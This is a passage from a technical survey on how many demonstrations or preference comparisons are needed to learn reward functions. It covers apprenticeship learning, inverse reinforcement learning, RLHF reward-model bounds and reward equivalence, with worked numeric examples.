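Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, remove the factor d. When the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, the error in the return is a weighted average of the errors in the d features, so it can't be larger than the largest of them. The precision needed for each feature then no longer depends on how many others there are. Their bound is

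m ≥ 2/(ε′(1 − γ))² · ln(2d/δ),

where ε′ is at most a third of ε. The following numbers of demonstrations allow a loss of at most a tenth of the largest possible return, with δ = 0.05:

| Features | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12,000 | 10,800 |
| 100 | 166,000 | 14,900 |

Going from 10 features to 100 multiplies the older bound by almost 14 and raises the newer one by 38%. The two are close at ten features because the newer bound divides ε by three, which makes it nine times as large. With fewer than nine features, the older bound is smaller. Syed and Schapire believe that the sharper analysis also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method, and they don't claim that their own algorithm needs less data.

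The logarithmic growth depends on keeping the total weight at 1 as features are added. If each new feature had as large a weight as the old ones, the possible error in the return would grow in proportion to d, and by the same argument, keeping it below a fixed amount would take on the order of d²·log d demonstrations. But the range of possible returns could also grow in proportion to d. In that case, keeping the error below a fixed share of the range would still take only on the order of log d demonstrations.

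Both bounds are pessimistic. Abbeel and Ng tested their method on a grid of 128 by 128 cells divided into 64 regions, with one feature per region. At the tolerances used above, their formula gives about 100,000 demonstrations, but in the simulation a few were enough to come close to the expert's performance. This is partly because an agent can be in only one region at a time. The 64 rescaled totals therefore add up to 1, so they can't all vary widely, and their squared errors sum to at most 1/m on average, however many regions there are. A program that copied the expert's action in every cell where it had seen her, and moved at random elsewhere, needed far more demonstrations than their method.

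A learner that matches the expert also copies her faults. The robot above takes the street a quarter of the time, like the courier, though always taking the park would earn −5 instead of −5.25. Syed and Schapire avoid this problem when the designer knows whether more of each feature is good or bad. Their algorithm looks for the policy with the largest worst-case advantage over the expert across all weights with the right signs.

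The new algorithm was tested in a driving simulator with three features: collisions, leaving the road, and speed. One demonstrator drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. Feature matching reproduced her 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second, while the new algorithm drove at medium speed and had neither. It produced the same figures without any demonstrations, so in that case its behavior came entirely from the signs assigned to the features. A designer who isn't sure of a sign can include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the algorithm matches the demonstrator, as feature matching does.

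### When the learner doesn't know how the world responds

All of these figures assume that the learner already knows the transition probabilities, meaning how likely each action is to lead to each next state. Without them, the learner can't work out the averages of a policy it hasn't tried. Demonstrations are a poor way to learn these probabilities, because a good courier rarely shows what happens after a bad turn.

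Syed and Schapire sketch a remedy. The learner estimates the transitions for the state–action pairs that the expert visits often and treats every other pair as leading to a dead end. With S states and A actions, the number of demonstrations that suffices is then of order

S³A/(8ε³) · ln(S³A/(δε)),

plus a smaller term. For 100 states, 4 actions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, that is about ten billion with the constant set to 1. The formula is only an upper bound, and a loose one, but it doesn't contain the number of features at all. Nearly all of the ten billion demonstrations would serve to learn about the streets, and a few thousand would do for the courier's averages. A good map or simulator makes the larger part unnecessary.

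### Recovering the reward itself

Matching the courier's averages, like copying her actions, may not work in a new environment, because the averages she achieves in one city may be impossible to achieve in another. In the new city, the learner needs her reward, or at least the set of rewards that would explain her behaviour.

Most theory on learning rewards from demonstrations concerns small state spaces in which every state, or every state-action pair, can have its own reward, so each state or pair is in effect its own feature. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) proves or reviews three results showing that the number of samples needed depends on how much of the reward the learner has to determine.

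Komanduru and Honorio (2021) study the least demanding task. Their learner has to identify one reward from a finite set, in problems with two actions, rewards that depend only on the state, and an expert whose choice always beats the alternative by a minimum amount. Trajectories start in each state with equal probability. According to Metelli and colleagues, the learner needs at least on the order of S·log S trajectories, where S is the number of states. With a constant factor of 1, that is about 460 trajectories for 100 states. The number of random starting points needed to hit every state at least once grows at the same rate.

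An earlier paper by Metelli and other co-authors (2021) estimates all the rewards that fit the expert's behaviour, but checks the estimate against one reference reward at a time. For discounted problems it gives an upper bound of order

γ²SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²),

up to logarithmic factors. These samples are queries. The learner may put the robot in any state, try any action, see where it ends up, and ask what the expert would have done there.

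The 2023 paper demands that the estimated set be right as a whole. Every reward that fits the true problem must have a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε at each state, action and step, and the same must hold in the other direction. For tasks of H steps in which the transition probabilities stay the same throughout, Metelli and colleagues prove that any method needs at least on the order of

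H²SA/ε² · (log(1/δ) + S)

queries. If the probabilities can differ from step to step, H² becomes H³. A plain strategy that samples every state and action equally often achieves both bounds up to logarithmic factors, so the growth rate is essentially settled. Once S is well above log(1/δ), doubling the number of states quadruples the number of queries. For 20 steps, 100 states, 4 actions and ε = δ = 0.01, the expression comes to about 170 billion, though the true constant may be far from 1.

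The two terms in the bracket come from two families of problems used in the proof. In the first, the expert always takes the same action, and one of the alternatives is slightly more likely than the rest to lead to a particular state. The rewards that fit her behaviour depend on which alternative it is, so the learner has to test all of them, and keeping its probability of error to at most δ multiplies the data needed by a factor of log(1/δ). In the second, each alternative can lead the robot to any of S next states, with probabilities that follow one of roughly 2^S possible patterns. The learner needs about S bits of information to tell that many patterns apart, by the same kind of counting argument as for comparisons.

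The main version of the theorem assumes that the learner already knows the expert's policy, so all 170 billion queries sample the transitions. The learner needs to know the transitions to interpret the expert's choices. If the courier avoids a tunnel, she may dislike tunnels, or the tunnel may often be jammed. The learner must know how often it is jammed to tell what her choice implies about the reward.

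The expert's own choices can take much less data to learn. Metelli and colleagues show that the learner only needs to find out which actions she ever takes in each state, not how often, because an optimal expert takes only optimal actions. If she always takes the same action in a given state and step, one question per state and step is enough, or 2,000 in the example. If her actions vary, the learner needs more questions, about 300 in a state to have a 95% chance of seeing an action that she takes there 1% of the time.

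Metelli and colleagues give an example in which restricting rewards to depend only on the state makes the set of fitting rewards unstable. Suppose a courier can take either of two roads, each of which sometimes leads to drop-off point A and sometimes to B. The right-hand road leads to each point half the time, and she always takes the left-hand one. If the left-hand road leads to A 50.1% of the time, her choice means that A is at least as good as B, but if the figure is 49.9%, it means that B is at least as good as A. A tiny error in the estimated probability can therefore replace the right set of rewards with one that ranks A and B the opposite way. When the reward may also depend on the action, she may like the left-hand road itself, and the same error hardly changes the set. The researchers add that the example is a problem for methods that recover the whole set by estimating transitions,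 and doesn't prove that such rewards are unlearnable.

These counts are out of reach for large state spaces unless the learner settles for less than the full set of rewards.

### Counting surprises across many tasks

A robot that works for the same person every day can start before it knows her whole reward, and ask for a demonstration when it gets something wrong. Amin, Jiang and Singh, in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count how often that happens. In their set-up, the person's preferences stay the same across tasks, and each task adds its own goal. The robot knows each task's goal and transition probabilities, but not the person's preferences. Their example is a self-driving car that is rewarded for parallel parking and boxes in the neighbouring cars, because nobody has told it about courtesy. In each task the robot proposes a policy, and if the policy falls more than ε short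 of the best one, the person is surprised and demonstrates what she would have done.

If her standing preferences are linear in d features, the number of surprises is at most of order d²·log(d/ε), even when an adversary picks the tasks. The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid that contains all the weight vectors still possible and acts as if the one at its centre were true. A surprise means that her demonstrated behaviour is better than the robot's under the true weights, although it was no better under the central ones. This rules out all the weight vectors on one side of a hyperplane through the centre. The algorithm then encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid.

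Each surprise shrinks the volume by at least a factor of e^(−1/(2(d+1))). The enclosing step wastes a lot of space in high dimensions, so the factor gets closer to 1 as d grows. The volume can't shrink forever, because weights very close to the true ones never get ruled out. Dividing the total possible shrinkage by the shrinkage per surprise gives a limit of

2d(d + 1)·ln(4√d/ε).

For ε = 0.1, that is about 1,100 surprises with ten features and 121,000 with a hundred.

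Amin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can guarantee fewer than on the order of d·log(1/ε) surprises. Their adversary asks about one feature at a time and sets the task's own reward so that the robot has an even chance of being wrong. Each pass through the features causes about d/2 surprises and halves the uncertainty about every weight. The total is roughly 17 surprises for ten features and 166 for a hundred. Worst-case growth is somewhere between linear and quadratic in d, and for 100 features the two limits differ by a factor of more than 700.

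The dependence on ε is only logarithmic because each demonstration shows the person's exact optimal policy. If she shows a single trajectory instead, the robot has to collect a batch of surprises before it can safely cut the ellipsoid, and the bound rises to about d²/ε², up to logarithmic factors. She also has to start her trajectory from the state where the robot went wrong, because a trajectory from the beginning might never come near that state, and the robot would then learn nothing about its mistake.

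A robot that rarely surprises anyone hasn't necessarily learned the person's preferences. If the task never changes, it can copy the first demonstration and never surprise anyone again. A learner can identify the preferences much better if it may design its own tasks. Amin and colleagues let it build an environment where the person chooses, in every state, between staying put and moving to a reference state. Her choices give one yes-or-no answer about each state, and changing the task's rewards between demonstrations allows a binary search for each state's reward. With rewards between −1 and 1, four demonstrations locate the reward of every state to within 0.1, whether there are ten states or a thousand. Each demonstration contains a choice for every state, however, so the amount of information she supplies still grows with the number of states.

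### Learning from correct answers

Many tasks have a large number of equally good solutions. A maths problem may have millions of correct write-ups that differ in method, wording or punctuation, and a student needs to produce only one of them. Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, study a learner that sees one correct answer to each of a set of questions and must then answer new questions correctly. They argue that supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a language model on expert-written answers, is this kind of problem.

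The usual approach is imitation, which fits a policy to the demonstrated answers by maximum likelihood. If the demonstrator's policy belongs to a known finite set, the error is proportional to the logarithm of the set's size, divided by the number of demonstrations m. But a set that includes every way of choosing among a million correct answers is enormous. Joshi and colleagues instead assume only that the rule for what counts as correct belongs to a finite set of N candidate reward functions. The demonstrator may choose among the correct answers in any way.

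Their algorithm gives every candidate a weight of 1. For each question it adds up, for each possible answer, the weights of the candidates that accept it, and gives the answer with the highest total. Then it sees the demonstrator's answer and updates the weights in three ways:

- A candidate that rejects her answer drops to zero.
- A candidate that accepts her answer but rejects the algorithm's own has its weight doubled.
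- A candidate that accepts both keeps its weight.

Nobody tells the algorithm whether its own answer was right, but it still makes at most log₂N mistakes. It chose the answer with the highest total weight, so the candidates that accept only the demonstrator's answer had no more total weight than the candidates that accept only the algorithm's. The first group's weights double and the second group's drop to zero, so the sum of all weights never rises above its initial value of N. The true reward function always accepts the demonstrator's answer, and its weight doubles whenever the algorithm makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed N. With 1,000 candidates the algorithm makes at most 9 mistakes, and with a million at most 19.

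Without the doubling, the algorithm would only discard the candidates that reject her answer and take an unweighted majority vote among the rest. Each mistake might then eliminate only one candidate, so the number of mistakes could grow in proportion to N.

For random questions and a demonstrator who is always right, Joshi and colleagues turn this into a bound on the share of new questions that the learner gets wrong:

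(16·log N + 12·log(2/δ)) / m.

With natural logarithms and δ = 0.05, reducing the error to 5% takes about 3,100 demonstrations for 1,000 candidates and 5,300 for a million. If the demonstrator is sometimes wrong, the error can shrink more slowly, at worst as 1/√m.

Imitation can fail on problems that Joshi and colleagues' algorithm solves easily. Suppose a question has 20 possible answers. Eleven are correct under the true rule and ten under a false rule, and the only answer correct under both is the one the demonstrator always gives. The imitator considers two policies, each of which chooses uniformly among the answers that are correct under one of the rules. The policy based on the false rule gives the demonstrator's answer with probability 1/10, and the one based on the true rule gives it with probability 1/11. Maximum likelihood therefore selects the false rule's policy, and more demonstrations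 only increase that policy's likelihood advantage. The imitator is then right one time in ten. The algorithm gives the answer that is correct under both rules, so it is always right. Joshi and colleagues prove that with enough possible answers, the accuracy of this kind of imitator can be arbitrarily close to zero, however many demonstrations it sees.

Letting the imitator choose any policy that is correct under at least one candidate rule doesn't help. Suppose one rule accepts only the answer "no", another accepts both "yes" and "no", and the first is the true rule. The demonstrator always answers "no", which is consistent with both rules. On a question it hasn't seen, the imitator may follow the second rule and answer "yes". The weighted vote selects "no" because both rules accept it.

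The weighted vote has an advantage because it doesn't have to learn how the demonstrator chooses among correct answers. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner who knows this needs no data to answer perfectly. But if there are infinitely many questions, no number of demonstrations would let it reproduce the demonstrator's particular mix of answers. Imitation works well when the set of possible demonstrator policies is small, and its error then falls at the same 1/m rate. Imitation's failures therefore don't show that fine-tuning by maximum likelihood fails in practice, where a network's training and architecture restrict how it behaves on new questions.

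Log N can also be large when the reward has many features. If a linear reward has d weights and each can take ten values, there are 10^d candidates, and log N is 2.3d. At the same 5% error and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 8,300 demonstrations for ten features and 74,600 for a hundred, so it grows almost in proportion to d. Syed and Schapire's bound grows only with log d because it uses the fact that the reward is a weighted sum. Joshi and colleagues point out that the two methods are closely related, and that treating each candidate reward as a feature turns log d into log N.

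Computation is a separate obstacle. The algorithm keeps a weight for every candidate, and a network with a billion 32-bit parameters can represent up to 2^(32 billion) candidates. By the sample bound, the number of demonstrations needed would be proportional to the parameter count, but nobody could run the algorithm as written on a network that size.

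## Why no single formula gives the number of samples

With ten features, the formulas for comparisons have so far given 33, 260, 1,300 and 5,200 answers. These numbers differ because the goal, the noise in the answers and the assumptions about the true reward differ. Each formula is valid under its own assumptions. The one that gives 260, for predicting the choices of a customer who never makes a mistake, is unusually general because it holds whichever pairs come up.

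Outside that case, when her answers are noisy or the goal is to recover the weights or keep regret low, any formula in d, ε and δ alone fails for some set of pairs. A valid formula also has to include how close or how far apart the options can be and which of them people compare, and it has to assume a model of how people choose.

### Nearly tied pairs

Suppose a company asks about the same two routes again and again and trusts the majority. If each answer is right with probability 1/2 + t, Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a wrong majority after n answers to e^(−2t²n), which falls to δ when

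n = ln(1/δ) / (2t²).

If customers pick the better route 90% of the time, t is 0.4, and ten answers give 95% confidence. If they pick it 51% of the time, t is 0.01, and the company needs about 15,000 answers for the same confidence. These figures come from Hoeffding's inequality, which overestimates the number needed. More exact calculations give 3 and about 6,800, so the second case still needs over 2,000 times as many answers as the first.

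Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 51% preference corresponds to a margin of 0.04. The delivery customer's weight on distance from people is +1 per metre, so she picks a route 51% of the time when it stays four centimetres further from people than an otherwise identical one. Halving the difference to two centimetres quadruples the number of answers needed.

Ge and colleagues prove an impossibility result using pairs of nearly equal options. They assume that the chance of a person picking the worse option approaches one half as the options become equally good, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Suppose an adversary always presents the same near-tie, in which one route is slightly faster and the other slightly quieter. The learner's error on new pairs is then either 0 or 100%, so getting it below any ε requires ranking this one pair correctly. In the proof, the person's chance of a mistake is within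 e^(−1/ε) of one half, and the number of comparisons needed is at least on the order of e^(1/ε), or about 22,000 for ε = 0.1. This number grows faster than any polynomial in 1/ε.

The order given in the proof is valid but loose. The proof counts only 1/t answers to find out whether a probability is above or below one half, but this takes on the order of 1/t². With 1/t², the figure for ε = 0.1 is about 490 million. Ge and colleagues use 1/t² themselves in a later theorem, where the learner repeats each question and takes the majority answer. Even the exponential depends on how close a tie the adversary picks, and for any number of comparisons, the adversary can pick a pair so close that this number is too few. So unless something limits how close the options can be, no finite number of comparisons is enough for every distribution of pairs.

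Getting a near-tie wrong may do little practical harm. A learner that gets the four-centimetre pair wrong has an error of 100%, but a robot acting on this mistake loses only 0.04 in true reward. Near-ties may also make up a small share of the data. If margins are spread evenly from −5 to 5, only 0.8% of them lie within 0.04 of zero, and a learner can get all of those wrong and still have an error below 5%.

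Ge and colleagues recover efficient learning with a condition of this kind, the Tsybakov noise condition. The share of pairs on which the chance of a mistake exceeds 1/2 − t must shrink at least as fast as a power of t. According to the paper, the Bradley–Terry model meets the condition if the pairs are well spread out in feature space, with no dense clumps, no holes near the centre and few extreme values. An existing algorithm can then predict the customer's choices from a number of comparisons of order

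(d/ε)^(O(1/α)) · log(1/δ),

multiplied by further factors that describe the spread of the pairs. The parameter α lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when near-ties are rarer. For evenly spread margins, it is 1/2. This bound is polynomial, but the O in the exponent hides a constant, which matters a great deal. With ten features and ε = 0.05, d/ε is 200, so an exponent of 2 gives 40,000 and an exponent of 3 gives 8 million. The theorem shows that learning is feasible, but nobody could use it to set a budget.

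Pairs that the customer finds almost equal are useful for learning the weights themselves. When she never makes mistakes, her answer about a lopsided pair rules out very little, because nearly all possible weights would give the same answer. Confining the weights to a small region requires hyperplanes that pass close to the true weights, and these come from the nearly equal pairs. A company that uses whatever pairs arise may never get such pairs.

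In Ge and colleagues' extreme case, described earlier, one route in every pair is better on all features. Ge and colleagues show that every answer can then fit two weight vectors that are √2 apart, the maximum distance when weights are non-negative and add up to 1. For at least one of these vectors, the learner's squared error is 1/2 or more at least half the time, however many comparisons it gets.

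### Very wide margins

A customer's mistakes show how wide a margin is, but she makes few when it is very wide. If she picks the better option with probability p, the Fisher information about the margin from one answer is p(1 − p). This is 1/4 for a tie and falls roughly as e^(−margin) when the margin is wide. Measuring the margin with a standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 100/(p(1 − p)) answers.

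| Margin | Picks the better option | Answers to order the pair (95% confidence) | Answers to measure the margin to ±0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 51% | 15,000 | 400 |
| 1 | 73% | 29 | 510 |
| 3 | 95% | 8 | 2,200 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 7 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 6 | 2.2 million |

The two columns of answers run in opposite directions, so no margin is ideal for both purposes.

The bounds contain exponential factors because a guarantee has to hold for the widest margin that its assumptions allow. Pukdee and colleagues assume that all rewards lie between −B and B, so margins can reach 2B. Their error bound contains the factor 1/c_B, where c_B is the value of p(1 − p) at a margin of 2B. This factor is about 9.5 for B = 1, 405 for B = 3 and 22,000 for B = 5.

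This factor depends partly on an arbitrary choice of zero. The park, the street and the riverside have rewards of −5, −6 and −9, which requires B = 9 and gives a factor of 66 million. Adding 7 to all three rewards leaves every comparison unchanged, but B drops to 2 and the factor to 57. The factor is also calculated as if every compared pair had the widest possible margin, so it overstates the data needed when the rewards in most pairs are fairly close.

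Whether the learner has to measure wide margins depends on what the robot will do. If the robot only chooses between the street and a motorway, it needs only their ranking. If it can take a shortcut that has a 1% chance of ending on the motorway, it also needs the size of the difference. If the motorway is 5 units worse, the risk lowers the expected reward by 0.05 and may be worth taking. If it is 500 units worse, the risk lowers the expected reward by 5. Customers would pick the street almost every time in both cases, so direct comparisons of the street and the motorway could hardly show which case is true.

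Even for choosing single responses, the known guarantees often include the exponential factor. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* (2025) aims to remove it in online RLHF, where the learner collects new comparisons in rounds. The goal is a near-optimal policy, which doesn't require an accurate value for every margin. Collecting data in rounds could plausibly help, because once the learner has found a good response, it can compare new candidates with that one instead of with a terrible one, which makes the relevant margins smaller.

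### Which options people compare

A margin describes a single pair, but the amount of data needed also depends on how the comparisons connect the options. If customers compare the park only with the street, and the riverside only with a canal path, no number of answers can show whether the park is better than the canal path, unless known features link the two.

Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity. For any two candidate reward functions, they average the squared difference between the margins the two assign to each compared pair. They divide this average by the variance of the difference between the two functions over the options where the learned reward will be used. Connectivity is the smallest value of this ratio for any two candidates. It is zero if two candidates agree on every compared pair but rank other options differently.

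Suppose there are 16 options, each with its own unknown score. If people compare all pairs equally often, the connectivity is about 2.1. If they compare each option only with its neighbours in a chain, it is about 0.04, or 52 times lower, because estimating the margin between the two ends means adding up 15 estimates, each with its own error. When the reward is linear and the features are centred, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix comparing the variation in the training pairs with that in the test options. It measures how well the data cover the worst-covered direction in feature space.

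Their main result combines connectivity with the margin. Let E be the bound on the average squared error in a predicted margin. It is proportional to 1/(c_B × connectivity), and for typical sets of candidates it shrinks as 1/√n, which is slower than the d/n rate for linear rewards but applies to any kind of reward function. For any threshold k, the share of new pairs that the learner orders correctly is at least

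P(true margin is k or more in size) − E/k².

The first term is the share of pairs with margins of at least k, and the second is an upper limit on the share with errors large enough to reverse such a pair. If margins are spread evenly from 0 to 2 and E is 0.002, the best choice of k is 0.2, which guarantees 85% accuracy. If connectivity is one-eighth as high, E rises to 0.016, the best k is 0.4, and the guarantee falls to 70%. Wider margins raise the first term, but they also allow a larger B, which increases E.

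Pukdee and colleagues tested this with simulated choices among 16 items. They used a small two-layer neural network as the true reward and trained another network of the same design on the simulated comparisons, with five random seeds per setting.

The first experiment replaced the true rewards with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which made the smallest margin as large as possible. The network learned the evenly spaced rewards more accurately than the true ones, and the advantage was largest with few comparisons and on the pairs whose original margins were smallest. The spacing probably widened many other margins too, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the smallest one.

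The second experiment kept the rewards fixed and varied how the losing option in each pair was drawn, from nearly always a poor one to nearly always a good one. Both extremes lowered the connectivity. Low connectivity reliably went with low accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy, because connectivity describes the two candidates that are hardest to tell apart, and the true reward may be far from both.

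In the third experiment, the researchers multiplied all rewards by a constant and then chose the losing options to maximise connectivity. This raised connectivity for every constant but improved accuracy only when the constant was large, because small constants left the margins too narrow for higher connectivity to help. A company can't easily act on either quantity. It can't widen its customers' margins, and the researchers note that their method of designing the data assumes the true reward is already known.

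### When people don't choose as the model assumes

Every number so far is for a learner that has the right model of how people choose. If the model is wrong, more data makes the learner more certain of a wrong answer. Pukdee and colleagues show that a Bradley–Terry fit then converges to the Bradley–Terry model whose predicted probabilities are closest on average to the real ones. The average is over the compared pairs, so a pair that people compare more often counts for more.

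Suppose a third of customers rank three routes in the order park, street, riverside, another third in the order street, riverside, park, and the rest in the order riverside, park, street. Each customer is consistent, but two thirds prefer the park to the street, two thirds the street to the riverside, and two thirds the riverside to the park. The Bradley–Terry model gives each route one score, so it can't represent this cycle, and the ranking it produces can depend on who collected the data.

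If 80% of the comparisons are between the park and the street and the other two pairs get 10% each, the fit ranks the park first, the riverside second and the street last. It predicts that the park beats the riverside 57% of the time, but the real figure is 33%. If instead 80% of the comparisons are between the street and the riverside, the street comes first. These results assume unlimited data, so only a different mix of pairs or a different model would change them.

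False beliefs are harder to detect. Suppose the delivery customer wants the robot to keep away from people, but wrongly believes that each extra metre of distance uses another two tenths of the battery. Her weights are +1 per metre of distance and −1 per tenth of the battery, so each metre counts as +1 − 2 = −1 in her choices. Her answers follow the Bradley–Terry model perfectly, but with a weight of −1 on distance instead of +1. The learner becomes more and more certain of this weight, and the robot favours routes that pass close to people. Because the model fits, no statistical test on her answers would reveal a problem, and somebody would have to find out what she believes about the battery.

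Random mistakes do less harm if they favour neither option. If a customer answers at random 10% of the time and the learner ignores this, a margin of 10 looks like a margin of about 2.9, because she picks the worse option in 5% of cases. The learner still ranks any single pair correctly but underestimates the margin, so a robot weighing a small risk of a terrible outcome could take that risk too readily.

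The error can also come from the set of candidate rewards. Pukdee and colleagues give a second bound for when people follow the Bradley–Terry model but no candidate matches their true reward, for example because a feature is missing. Two of its terms don't shrink as n grows. One is the best candidate's squared error in predicted probabilities, divided by the connectivity and by the square of c_B. With B = 3, an error of one percentage point adds about 16 to the bound on the squared margin error, before dividing by the connectivity. When margins are wide, very different margins give nearly the same probabilities, so a candidate can predict choices almost perfectly and still have the margins badly wrong.

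### Neural networks

Nobody can evaluate the bounds for a neural network. Pukdee and colleagues' bound includes the Rademacher complexity of the candidate set, which measures how well the candidates can fit random answers. A large network can often fit random answers almost perfectly, and then the bound guarantees nothing. Computing connectivity requires a search over all pairs of candidates. Pukdee and colleagues estimated it for their two-layer network by training two networks to minimize the ratio, but training can miss the minimum, so the estimate may be too high.

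Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, list further obstacles. Some bounds depend on the true parameters, which the learner doesn't know. The bound that Zhu and colleagues give for nonlinear rewards includes a term that stays the same however large n becomes. Chen and colleagues claim a bound without that term, on the order of

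C · √((d + log(1/δ))/n),

where d is now the number of network parameters. In one version, C depends only on the data and the learned parameters, and the paper describes this version as computable.

The improvement is slight for linear rewards, because the extra term in Zhu and colleagues' linear bound comes from an optional adjustment and disappears when that adjustment is set to zero. For networks, the new bound shrinks to zero as n grows, but only under conditions that large reward models don't meet.

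The main condition is that the gradients of the margins vary in every direction of parameter space, so that the smallest eigenvalue of a certain d × d matrix is above zero. Each gradient describes how the margin of a compared pair would change if each parameter were adjusted slightly. Chen and colleagues say that the bound is vacuous if the smallest eigenvalue is zero. This is always the case when there are fewer comparisons than parameters, because each comparison adds only one direction to the matrix. Yao and colleagues' 1B language model had over 13,000 parameters for each comparison.

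More comparisons wouldn't necessarily help, because some networks have an eigenvalue of zero whatever the data. Adding a constant to every reward changes no margin, so a network with an adjustable constant in its output layer has such an eigenvalue. Chen and colleagues left this constant out of the network they tested. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling a unit's inputs and halving its output changes no reward, so these networks also have an eigenvalue of zero.

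The bound for nonlinear rewards also holds only once n exceeds some threshold, which the theorem doesn't specify. One can work out part of it, because a term in the formula has to be positive. This requires n to be more than

8 · (d·c/(a·ζ))² · ln(2d²/δ),

where c limits the second derivatives of the reward, a is the smallest eigenvalue and ζ is the smallest value of p(1 − p) for any compared pair and any allowed parameters. ζ can't exceed 1/4 and shrinks exponentially as the range of rewards widens. With ζ = 1/4, a = c = 1 and δ = 0.05, a network with 84 parameters needs over 11 million comparisons before the guarantee applies. A nearly linear network would have a smaller c and might need far fewer, but the requirement still grows slightly faster than the square of the number of parameters.

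Chen and colleagues' main experiment used a network of exactly that size to learn the reward of a simulated running robot. It started with 100 comparisons and added 50, well below the 11 million. The theory didn't provide a sample size there, but the smallest eigenvalue was a good guide to which comparisons to add. Accuracy rose from 73% to 96% when they chose the additions to raise this eigenvalue, but only to 77% when they chose them at random. They also concede that the eigenvalue is hard to compute for large networks, and they leave open what happens if no setting of the parameters gives the true reward.

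### Low prediction error and high regret

A company could measure its reward model's error on new comparisons from the same source instead of relying on theory, but a low error wouldn't show that a policy trained on the model is any good. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if the data cover everything the policy could do, a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But it also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model can reach that level and still lead to a policy with high regret.

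This is because training selects whatever the learned reward rates highest. Suppose 0.1% of the trips in the data go through a playground, whose true reward is −30. The learned reward assigns the playground −4 and is exactly right for the other three routes. Its average error over the trips is 0.001 × 26, or 0.026. If the two routes in each new comparison come independently from the same trips, about 0.2% of comparisons involve the playground, so the learned reward orders at least 99.8% of them correctly. But −4 is the highest learned reward, so the robot drives through the playground every time, for a regret of 25.

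A similar calculation shows when a low average error guarantees low regret. If every route makes up at least a share q of the data and the average error is ε, the errors on the chosen route and the best route add up to at most ε/q, so the regret is also at most ε/q. With q = 10% and ε = 0.05, the regret is at most 0.5, which for the three original routes means it is zero. If the playground route makes up only 0.1% of the data, the average error would have to be below 0.001 to keep the regret under 1. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, most with a probability close to zero, so this guarantee would require an error of practically zero.

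Developers usually limit how far RLHF can move a policy from a reference policy, typically the model before this training. *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* follows earlier theory in modelling this limit as a penalty on the KL divergence, a measure of how much the two policies' probabilities differ. Under this penalty, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's learned reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

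Fluri and colleagues show that high regret remains possible with this kind of penalty. For example, a reference policy might give a harmful response 0.1% of the time. That response has a true reward of −10 but a learned reward of +10, and all other responses have a true and learned reward of 0. The average error on the reference policy's responses is only 0.02. With β = 1, training multiplies the harmful response's probability by about 22,000 before rescaling, and the trained policy gives that response 96% of the time. With β = 10, the trained policy gives it only 0.3% of the time, but a penalty that strong would also limit what the policy could gain from a correct reward model.

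The cautious method that Zhu and colleagues propose, which penalises options that the data barely cover, would avoid the playground. But it may also avoid an excellent option that nobody has compared. Chen and colleagues illustrate this with four trajectories and three features. Half of the comparisons are between the first and second trajectories, and half are between the second and third. Only the fourth trajectory has the third feature, whose true weight is 1, and it is by far the best. Since no comparison involves it, the cautious policy uses a pessimistic estimate of that weight and never chooses the fourth trajectory, so its regret is at least 1. If the true weight were 1,000, the data would be the same, and the regret would be at least 1,000.

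## Which reward functions express the same preference

In Chen and colleagues' example, the data leave an important weight undetermined, so the robot does badly. But often two reward functions fit the data equally well and it makes no difference which one the robot uses. Reward functions that agree on everything a stated use requires form an equivalence class. Redundancy means that a class has many members, and the robot can use any of them. Ambiguity is harmful because the reward functions that fit the data equally well differ in a way that matters for the use.

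### Constants and positive multiples

Adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds c + γc + γ²c + …, or c/(1 − γ), to the return of every trip that goes on forever. If all trips instead last the same number of steps, their returns also rise by equal amounts. In both cases, the difference in return between any two trips stays the same, so the choice probabilities and the ranking of policies do too.

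Adding a constant to the reward for every step can change which trips are preferred when trips differ in length. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) describes a task where an agent loses one point per step until it reaches its goal. If 2 is added to each step's reward, the agent gains one point per step and does best by never reaching the goal.

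Multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies every return by that number, so the ranking of policies stays the same whatever the length of the trips. But it changes the choice probabilities. Doubling the customer's rewards doubles the margin between the park and the street from 1 to 2, which raises her probability of picking the park under the Bradley–Terry model from 73% to 88%. A customer who never makes mistakes would give the same answers with either set of rewards.

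### Potential shaping

Potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999, can change a reward function almost beyond recognition. It assigns a number Φ(s), the potential, to every state and adds

γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

to the reward for each step. The potential works like a deposit that the robot receives on entering a state and pays back on leaving it.

Suppose that between deliveries the robot is either at the depot or in the town square, and at each step it can wait or go to the other place. The customer's reward is 1 for each step it waits in the square and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.5. A potential of 0 at the depot and 2 in the square changes the rewards as follows:

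| Reward function | Wait at depot | Go to square | Wait in square | Go to depot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shaped | 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 |

The original reward function rewards the robot for waiting in the square, while the shaped version rewards it for going there and penalizes it for leaving. Yet a robot that starts at the depot, goes to the square and stays there has a return of 0 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 under the original and 1 + 0 + 0 + … = 1 under the shaped version.

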